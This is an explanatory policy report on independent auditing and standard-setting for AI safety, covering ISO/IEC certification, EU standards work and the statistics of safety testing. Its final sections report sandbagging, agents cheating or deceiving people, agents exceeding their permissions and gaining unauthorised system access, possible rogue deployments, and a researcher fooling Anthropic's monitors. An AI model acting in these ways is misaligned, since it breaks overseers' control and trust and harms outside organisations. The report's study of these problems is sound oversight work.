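# Universal AI safety protocols designed and validated by impartial experts: feasibility and institutional design

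## What would impartial, universal AI safety rules involve?

Under proposals for impartial, universal AI safety protocols, independent experts would write the safety rules for AI systems and check that the rules work, and the same rules would bind everyone. A safety protocol is a stated set of tests, limits and procedures that a developer must follow before and after releasing a system. It might require a company to test whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, to guard the model against theft, and to hold back the release if the test goes badly. Several large developers already have documents like this, but they wrote them themselves, run most of the tests, and decide which results are bad enough to act on.

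*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives two reasons to distrust this arrangement at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. A company cannot fully foresee the risks of its own system, and the employees who judge whether a model is ready face pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early because their firm is competing on capability and speed. Most outside assessors work from public information. Those who get more usually work under privately negotiated contracts, and the developer has a good deal of influence over the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors may publish.

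In 2026 people who agree on little else about AI called for outside checks. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in mid-September that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and OpenAI as a company all backed some version of them. Two weeks later six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an "independent external auditor", although President Trump praised the signatories for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Critics of the industry had spoken up earlier. In May, *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) published a statement by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He read a reported White House plan for overseeing tests as an admission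 that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves.

Proposals for AI safety rules differ. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, describes proposals for audits of particular uses, a market of private certifiers, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outsiders stationed inside AI companies.

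### Four demands

The full proposal has four requirements: the rules are universal, experts design them, experts validate them, and those experts are impartial. A scheme can meet one of these and miss another. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories to the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have their own minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore check the companies against standards the companies wrote themselves, and those standards may be unfinished when the auditors start.

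"Universal" can mean all developers, all countries or all systems, and the arguments for each differ. The case for covering all developers is mainly economic. Audits cost money, so a careful company that pays for them is at a disadvantage against a careless one that doesn't, and the public remains exposed to the company with the weakest safety practices. Brundage and colleagues therefore want wide participation. Covering all countries also requires diplomacy. Musk's version, in which rival companies test one another's models, includes three or four leading Chinese developers, and Rubio-Licht doubts that the Chinese companies would readily cooperate.

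Hardly anyone who proposes universal rules means them to cover every AI system, since few people think spam filters need safety examiners. The rules therefore need a defined scope, and a badly chosen scope can make them ineffective. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT judge that its scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Universal rules can also set different requirements for different systems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, contains a single hazard scale for all models, with safeguards that get stricter as the hazard rises, based on the biosafety levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under such a scheme, the same scale would apply to every developer, but most would have little to do.

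Different experts should probably design and validate a safety protocol. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that readers have reason to doubt an audit firm's objectivity if it helped to design a company's safety controls and then reports that they work. (Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in strict rules about who may do the work.) The same doubt applies to the people who write a safety protocol, because they are badly placed to discover that it measures the wrong thing and could damage their reputations by announcing it.

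### The certification chain

Other industries divide this work among several bodies, in a sequence that runs from a standard through conformity assessment, certification, accreditation and regulation to liability in court. Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, whose standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines the basic terms.

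A standard is a published document that states what a product, process or organisation must achieve and how to check it. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Its web page *Conformity assessment* refers companies that want a certificate to outside certification bodies.

Conformity assessment is officially defined as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The assessor picks a sample, examines it by testing, inspection or audit, reviews whether that examination was adequate, reaches a decision and issues a statement. For an AI model, the sample might be a set of prompts and the records of a few training runs. ISO/IEC call the statement a declaration if a company issues it about its own product; a statement from an outside body is a certificate. One level up, an accreditation body attests that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent.

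Certifiers also repeat their checks, which the standard calls surveillance, and may suspend or withdraw a certificate when the product no longer meets the requirements. This is hard to apply to AI because a developer may adjust a model many times in a few months, whereas a kettle stays the same after it passes its test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They would tie each certificate to a particular model version and safety configuration, so that a material change requires a new review, but they concede that nobody has settled how large a change is material.

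Nothing in the chain so far is compulsory. An accreditation body can draw its authority from a government, from contracts or from acceptance in the market, and a company can do without a certificate if no law or customer requires one. A regulator can require certification, for instance by making the certificate a condition of sale. Miranda Bogen of CDT told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. In her view, they also need measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty on the company to fix what the testers find, and clarity about who is responsible for what.

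A certificate gives no legal guarantee by itself, as ISO/IEC note, but it may still matter in court if something goes wrong and the company faces a liability claim. The company can point to an independent audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, which Brundage and colleagues count among the reasons a developer might want one.

For frontier AI, much of this chain is missing, starting with the standards. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that there was no universally accepted set of audit criteria, and none detailed enough to use. Their paper recommends creating an accreditation programme for frontier auditors and an oversight body modelled on the US regulator of company auditors. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, without agreed standards regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them, and courts are less certain about who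 is liable. An auditor who starts work before a standard exists has to use the company's own criteria or invent some.

### First, second and third parties

Most of the 2026 proposals rely on the term "third party", which has a narrower meaning in the standards than in news coverage. A first party is whoever provides what is being assessed. ISO/IEC include designers, owners and even investors, so an investor that tested a developer's models would be a first party. A second party has a user's interest in what is being assessed. It is typically a customer, but can also be a consumer group or a regulator that enforces product law. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

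A government agency that tests AI models to enforce safety law is a second party under this definition, so "third-party assessment" and "government oversight" are different requests. This doesn't count against the agency, which has good reason to test thoroughly because it acts for the public.

The other consequence is that an assessment remains first-party if the developer controls the work, even when an outside firm carries it out. The standard's example is a consultant who performs a company's internal audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, uses "third-party" more loosely. It lists "supplementation" among the purposes of third-party assessment, meaning that outsiders give a developer extra expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing. This work can be valuable and may well make a model safer, but ISO and IEC would not call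 it third-party where the developer directs it. Since developers often influence the scope and publication of outside assessments, some of the checks that companies now describe as third-party would probably fail the ISO/IEC test. It is hard to know how many while the contracts stay private.

### What "validated" can mean

Suppose a protocol requires developers to ask each new model 500 questions about dangerous pathogens and to withhold any model that answers more than 100 correctly. A claim that experts have "validated" a model under this protocol could mean three different things.

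They could mean that the protocol works, and a model that scores below the limit really can't give a would-be attacker much help. They could mean that the company followed the protocol by asking all 500 questions of the model it was about to release and reporting the true score. Or they could mean that this particular model is safe enough to release, given its score, its other safeguards and the people who will use it.

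A company may faithfully follow a protocol that measures the wrong thing, or skip half the questions and release a model that happens to be harmless. Strictly, validating a protocol means establishing that it works, which is the hardest part. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes effective assessment of AI systems as an open technical problem, because evaluators struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they intend, and experts disagree about which risks matter most and how they would arise. Some models may also deliberately underperform during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and in that case a low score doesn't show what the model can do.

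Checking whether the company followed the protocol is more familiar work, close to what a financial auditor does. ISO and IEC call this verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true. They use "validation" for confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. Both compare something with requirements that have already been stated. Certification therefore takes the standard as given, so a certifier can report that a model meets a requirement without asking whether the requirement keeps anyone safe. Advocates of expert validation are often asking for more than certifiers ordinarily provide.

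Deciding whether to release a model is different because it includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone cause a disaster, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should bear in return for the benefits. A scheme that leaves the release decision to experts therefore gives them a political choice as well as a technical one.

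Outside work on AI addresses some of these questions more than others. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a forum post by Buck, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes assessors who generate new facts from assessors who analyse evidence from others. Buck doubts that a single organisation should do both, because the skills differ so much. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as those run by the non-profit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, generate facts that inform release decisions. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk analyses evidence for a similar purpose. The post includes reviews of whether a company followed its own safety policy only as a proposal. Of the work it lists, attempts to break safeguards come closest to testing whether a protocol works. One example is an outsider's attack on the monitors that Anthropic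 uses to watch its models.

One assessment can grade process and result separately. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a rubric that grades both how well a team designed, built and deployed its system and the quality of the result. Readers of the report can then see when a careful process led to a poor system, which a single certificate would not show.

### Impartiality, independence, neutrality and competence

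ISO/IEC standards define impartiality as the "presence of objectivity". ERA's *Impartiality*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces this wording from the standard for bodies that certify products, and NIST's *Impartiality*, from the US standards agency, gives the same phrase from the standard for testing laboratories. Objectivity here means that a body has no conflicts of interest, or has resolved them so that they do not distort its work. An expert with some connection to the industry can therefore qualify as impartial if the connection is known and someone has dealt with it, for example by keeping that expert away from the decision.

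ISO/IEC defines independence as an organisation's freedom from the control or authority of another. Independence makes impartiality more likely but does not guarantee it. Under Musk's plan for AI companies to test one another's models, each company would be independent of the one it tested, because no AI company controls its rivals. But a tester would gain from a competitor's delay, or might be lenient with a competitor that would soon test the tester's own model.

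The rules must also specify whom assessors should be independent from. Most proposals focus on independence from developers. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US government's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had received requests to report informally to a White House office. The centre could be entirely independent of the companies and still be open to pressure from politicians who want a model released or blocked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both political and commercial influence. Desai points out that the White House accord does not define what independence requires, who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest.

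Neutrality usually means taking no side, and the standards list it only as one of several words that help convey impartiality. Standards writers also use it in a technical sense. Under their "neutrality principle", a standard should be equally usable by a manufacturer, a customer or an independent body, with no stated preference among them. An ISO-style AI standard would therefore not, by itself, require outside validation. A law, a regulator or a large customer would have to add that requirement.

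Impartial experts also need to be competent. A retired judge with no ties to the industry might be impartial but unable to tell whether a model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Desai divides the necessary skills between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and internal controls. She argues that neither background qualifies a person to assess a whole AI system. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists for the parts it cannot do, while keeping responsibility for the conclusions. This is partly because few people have the technical skills, and many of those who do hold shares in the AI companies.

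## Who writes AI safety standards, and can they keep pace?

Most technical standards come from committees that work by consensus, which is slow. At ISO and IEC, the work starts with a proposal, whose backers must show that the standard meets a need, falls within the body's remit and has enough resources behind it, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service. A working group of specialists then writes a draft. Once the specialists agree on it, the draft goes to the full committee, where national delegations must also agree.

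Next, ISO sends the draft to all its national members, who have three months to collect comments in their own countries and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the countries active in the committee vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Otherwise, it returns to the committee. An eight-week ballot on the final text may follow, though ISO skips it by default. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a Standards Norway training course on standards work, gives a timetable of up to 36 months, including 24 before the national vote begins. A project that goes straight to the vote can finish in nine months.

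CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, have 34 national bodies as members (Euronews, 2025). The two committees follow a similar process, from working-group drafts through a public enquiry to a formal vote, but some of their standards have legal force, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Since 1985, many EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements", and the Commission asks the standards bodies to supply the technical detail. If the Commission approves a standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then counts as "harmonised", and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

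The standards bodies generally don't pay the experts who draft standards. Employers usually cover their time and travel, which makes it easier for a large company to send people than for a charity. The EU offsets this with grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The Commission puts these grants at about €4.2 million a year in total, for work on every subject from toys to lifts as well as AI. It concedes that these groups still struggle with the cost of taking part and the length of the process.

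### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. It relies on harmonised standards to spell those duties out. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission formally requested the standards from them in 2023, before the Act passed, and replaced that request with an amended one in 2025.

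The standards were due by August 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. By April, CEN and CENELEC were saying the standards would be ready in 2026. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, blamed the delay on the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources, the effort of reaching agreement in one of the largest and most diverse committees in memory, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered.

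In October 2025 the two organisations took emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would address any comments in the next version. The new target was the last quarter of 2026.

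The first standard appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for the quality management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems, covering governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The announcement's description of EN 18286 as "harmonized" was premature. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission starts its review only after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, and that companies gain the presumption of conformity only if the Commission then cites the standard. After the vote closed in June, the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed EN 18286 as not harmonised under the Act.

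The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies were worried because they lacked standards and guidelines to work from, according to *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, as reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council adopted the Omnibus on 29 June and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

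So providers of high-risk systems gained between sixteen months and two years, in large part because the standards were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that Brussels only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act overregulates and wanted lighter duties, but someone who wanted stricter ones could make the same objection.

The Commission has also proposed a regulation to replace the one that governs European standards work. One reason is that the present system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, especially software, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a think tank that favours open-source software. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

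### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure comes from a questionnaire that one of the committee's own task groups launched in March 2025, and outsiders would have trouble checking it. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity and affiliation, and the Commission has no official statistics. Even if the figure is right,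 the number of experts from each group is a poor guide to who does the drafting.

Some evidence contradicts the charge that large companies dominate standard-setting. The organisation for small businesses leads the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation has experts in every working group, though the environmental organisation seems mostly to observe.

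Corporate Europe Observatory also proposed that JTC 21 adopt rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected this, arguing that such a rule would keep out companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise". If the Commission is right, a committee free of conflicts would know too little to write the standards. ISO and IEC's looser test of impartiality would let experts with conflicts stay if someone dealt with those conflicts, but the public cannot see who employs the members of JTC 21.

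The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took the secrecy seriously. An April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman), notes that the Court has ordered access to finished harmonised standards but has not decided whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her office closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, it still asked for more openness, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

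### The Code of Practice

JTC 21's work for the AI Act concerns high-risk systems. The EU instead had independent experts write a code of practice for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. This code is the closest real example so far of outside experts designing AI safety rules.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises this part of the Act, ran the process. Its *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-Up* (2024), opened on 30 July 2024, invited model developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and other independent experts. The participants formed a plenary with four working groups. According to the European Commission, the AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, and everyone else could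 comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that 13 experts wrote the code and more than 1,000 stakeholders gave input.

The chairs produced three drafts and a final text in about ten months. The first draft, in November 2024, drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Model developers also presented their views in separate workshops, and the other participants were given minutes. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs admitted that because they had little time after receiving the feedback, they had mostly clarified the text, added missing details and worked on proportionality. The European Commission's *Third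 Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced the third draft on 11 March. That draft had a simpler structure and more refined commitments. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025.

According to IAPP, both sides complained throughout. *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the algorithm auditing company BABL AI, reports that civil society groups wanted stronger disclosure rules on copyright, while industry doubted that the demands were feasible. The final text commits signatories to document how their models comply with copyright law, to respect paywalls, and to keep their web crawlers away from sites with a reputation for piracy.

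The finished Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they can choose another way to show that they comply.

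Experts wrote the Code quickly, and most of the large Western developers signed it. Their independence is less clear. They did not represent the companies, but they were appointed by the AI Office, which now also chairs the signatories' taskforce on applying the Code and oversees compliance with the Act. No one has shown that the Code's measures prevent harm. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have judged only that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate legal compliance.

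### What the existing documents cover

Companies that want a certificate today mostly turn to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects, and keep improving how it handles them. An auditor can check all of this without testing a model. The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so two companies could both hold the certificate even if one's model were far more dangerous than the other's.

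The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system because the two texts differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in the purpose of their management systems. Broadly, a management standard helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, while the Act aims to protect other people from the product. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286 from scratch, with annexes that map it to ISO/IEC 42001 for companies already using that standard, as Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. EN 18286 fits the law better, but like ISO/IEC 42001 it concerns how an organisation works.

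ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements, including for auditors' competence, that accreditors can use to assess certifiers. It shares the limits of ISO/IEC 42001, since even a competent audit against that standard assesses only a company's management system.

In the United States the main reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It groups its advice under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Companies can adopt as much of it as they like, and it sets no pass mark for certification. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. Politics has influenced the framework's revision more than new models have. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate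 change. A government agency can often revise a document faster than an international committee can, but its revisions may depend on election results.

### Can standards keep up with the models?

JTC 21 began work seventeen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and took five years to publish its first standard for the AI Act. Developers now release new models every few months. This difference in speed can make standards for AI seem hopeless.

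The European delay is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because procedure caused much of it. The problems Smith lists (too much work, too few resources, too many people to satisfy, too little precedent) would have slowed the committee even if AI had not advanced. The Code of Practice covers the faster-moving technology but took ten months, because a small group of appointed experts could settle the text without a vote of 34 national bodies.

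How quickly a standard goes out of date depends on what it contains. A requirement to name the person responsible for a release decision will make sense for many generations of models. A list of 500 test questions about pathogens may be useless within a year, because the questions have leaked into training data or every new model answers them easily. Unfortunately, the durable requirements are the least useful for judging whether a particular model is safe. A standards body under pressure to write standards that last will probably write about management and leave out tests and limits, as the published standards mostly do.

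One reply is to regulate outcomes. A law could forbid the release of a model that gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, and the rule would still apply as new models appeared. EU product law has worked roughly like this since 1985, but the AI Act shows the difficulty. Its requirements for high-risk systems became law in 2024, and companies could in principle have worked out their own ways to meet them, but they wanted detailed standards. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance. When the standards didn't arrive, lawmakers postponed the requirements. An outcome rule lasts longer than a test, but someone still has to specify how to measure the outcome, and that method can go out of date as fast as any other.

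Another response is to revise standards continually. The emergency measures at CEN and CENELEC move towards this, since JTC 21 is to start on the next version of a standard as soon as it publishes the current one. But in Europe, each new version needs its own review and citation before companies can rely on it. Constant revision also favours organisations with the resources to keep taking part, and the consumer and trade-union groups already find the process too long.

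Splitting the document looks more promising. A stable core would state the duties, and a technical annex would hold the current tests and thresholds, which experts could replace every few months. The core might require every developer to test whether its models could help with biological weapons, and the annex would specify the test. Under ISO's ordinary rules, even the annex would be slow to update, because translation takes eight weeks and the national vote another twelve, nearly five months in total, not counting the time to resolve objections. Faster updates would need approval from someone other than the national bodies.

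The Code of Practice gives some idea of how long the detail can take even without such a vote. Its eighth commitment requires developers to divide responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance among their staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for doing so, but it appeared fifteen months after the Code, even though the duty is organisational and required no new test. An annex of model tests would need a permanent technical staff to maintain it. Whoever writes the annex would also hold considerable power, since moving a threshold could decide whether a company may release a model.

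## What evidence would show that an AI system is safe?

A release threshold is only useful if models that score below it are less dangerous than models that score above it. To check this, a validator can test what a model can do, attack its safeguards, examine how the developer trained and monitors it, and study what has gone wrong so far. These methods can show convincingly that a danger exists, but they are much worse at showing that none does.

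### What the model can do

A capability evaluation scores a model on a set of tasks. It supports the simplest safety argument: a model that can't help anyone design a pathogen won't help a terrorist design one, no matter what its training inclines it to do or how poor its safeguards are.

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may have the ability too. The testers may have written poor instructions or allowed too little time, or the model may have deliberately underperformed ("sandbagged"). Testers put a lot of work into getting the best performance they can out of a model, a process called "elicitation", but they can't tell when they have reached its maximum.

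In the spring of 2026 METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evidence on capabilities in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's infrastructure) and information from the companies about how they use AI agents. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse when a task needed strategic judgement, stealth or a good model of an opponent. METR also had to check the successes, because agents had cheated in some long tasks.

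METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it. This claim is fairly precise, but it depends heavily on what the agents were bad at, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

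### Safeguards, training and monitoring

Once a model can cause serious harm, developers can't base the case for its safety on limited capabilities. They can instead point to safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and monitors, which watch what AI agents do. A validator can test these safeguards by attacking them. A successful attack proves that a safeguard has a flaw, but an attack may fail only because the attacker lacked skill or patience.

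A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless judged that this would be very hard for current models. The researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and monitors that could read those notes would have caught them almost immediately. AI companies' best models can't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so they have no private notes. METR's confidence therefore depended on the models' architecture as much as on the monitors, and a new architecture could remove it.

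Testing a safeguard also doesn't show whether it is turned on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon classifiers were off. Outside experts could have attacked those classifiers all year, found them excellent and never learned that they were off for these exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August and downgraded its February verdict.

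Reviewing how a company trained a model can reveal reasons to expect a fault that no test has found. If training rewarded a model for appearing to finish its work, for instance, a reviewer would look for faked results. METR considered such incentives, along with experiments on "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it. But nobody can yet deduce a model's behaviour from a description of its training, and an outsider often has to take the description on trust. For example, it was important to know whether the companies had trained their models' written reasoning to look legible, and METR's only evidence was the companies' statements that they had not intentionally done so.

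### What has gone wrong

Evidence from real incidents avoids disputes about whether a test scenario is realistic. METR's spring assessment featured such incidents prominently and put little weight on benchmarks of models' inclinations or on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

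However, an incident record contains only what somebody has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which that search had missed. Staff came across it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

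The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low. One reason it gave in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was that the model had been deployed for weeks without major incidents. That reason was sound as far as anyone knew, and the January incident doesn't contradict it because it happened in a test, but the transcript was already in Anthropic's files when METR wrote its review and nobody had found it.

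Outsiders also depend on the company to report what it finds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the August disclosures moderately reassuring on balance, assuming Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model passes every test. How low can we then say its failure rate is?

If the model fails a fraction p of the time, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is unlikely when p is large, so the usual convention is to reject any p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

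A thousand tests without a failure therefore support only the claim that the model fails less than 0.3% of the time. The table applies such bounds to a model that handles 100 million relevant requests a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every ten days |

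The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. One failure in the thousand tests would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so in 48% of cases when run without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The drop is much too large to be due to chance with any reasonable number of cases. The 0% result is less informative, because finding no failures in 100 cases would be compatible with a true rate of 3%. OpenAI acknowledged in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

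Anthropic's second transcript scan found all four of the known incidents, but by the same arithmetic, four are too few to show that the scan is thorough. If those four were a random sample of all serious incidents, a scan that missed just over half of serious incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four.

Aviation shows how hard it is to prove by testing alone that a system will almost never fail. For the most serious failures of aircraft systems, engineers aim for a rate below one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years on a thousand test rigs running day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing could not establish such low failure rates for software. Running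 several separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the programs fail independently, which would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if all you know about a system is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is only about one half. Other evidence, such as evidence about the design, can justify more confidence, but they did not think it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

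AI developers can copy the system they are testing, which gives them an advantage over aircraft makers. Ten thousand copies of a model could complete three million one-hour tasks in less than two weeks. Grading the results is harder, and the grader would probably have to be another AI model. If the grader detected only half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would double to 6/n. A rich developer could still make n large. But the formula also assumes that the tests are independent of one another and representative of real use, and AI tests are usually neither.

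### Why the assumptions fail

If a team writes 20 scenarios and has a language model reword each one 50 times, it has 1,000 tests, but an AI system that passes one version of a scenario will probably pass most of the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ measures how closely results within a cluster agree, from 0 to 1. If m is 50 and ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 15.7 and the 1,000 tests are worth about 64. If the system passes every test, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to nearly 5%, though the correction is only approximate when there are no failures to count. If the rewording made no difference to the results, the team would in effect have 20 tests and a bound of about 14%.

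The wording of test questions can affect the results of a safety evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether 17 text models and six speech models would admit to being AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. A team that wrote all its questions in one style could therefore get a precise but misleading result.

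A representative test set would resemble the requests the model will receive in use, and nobody has a list of those before release. Even a perfect sample of ordinary use would leave out attackers, who look for inputs that get past the model's safeguards. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 does so. An ordinary user will almost never enter one, but an attacker whose program tries 10,000 random phrasings has a 63% chance of finding one that works.

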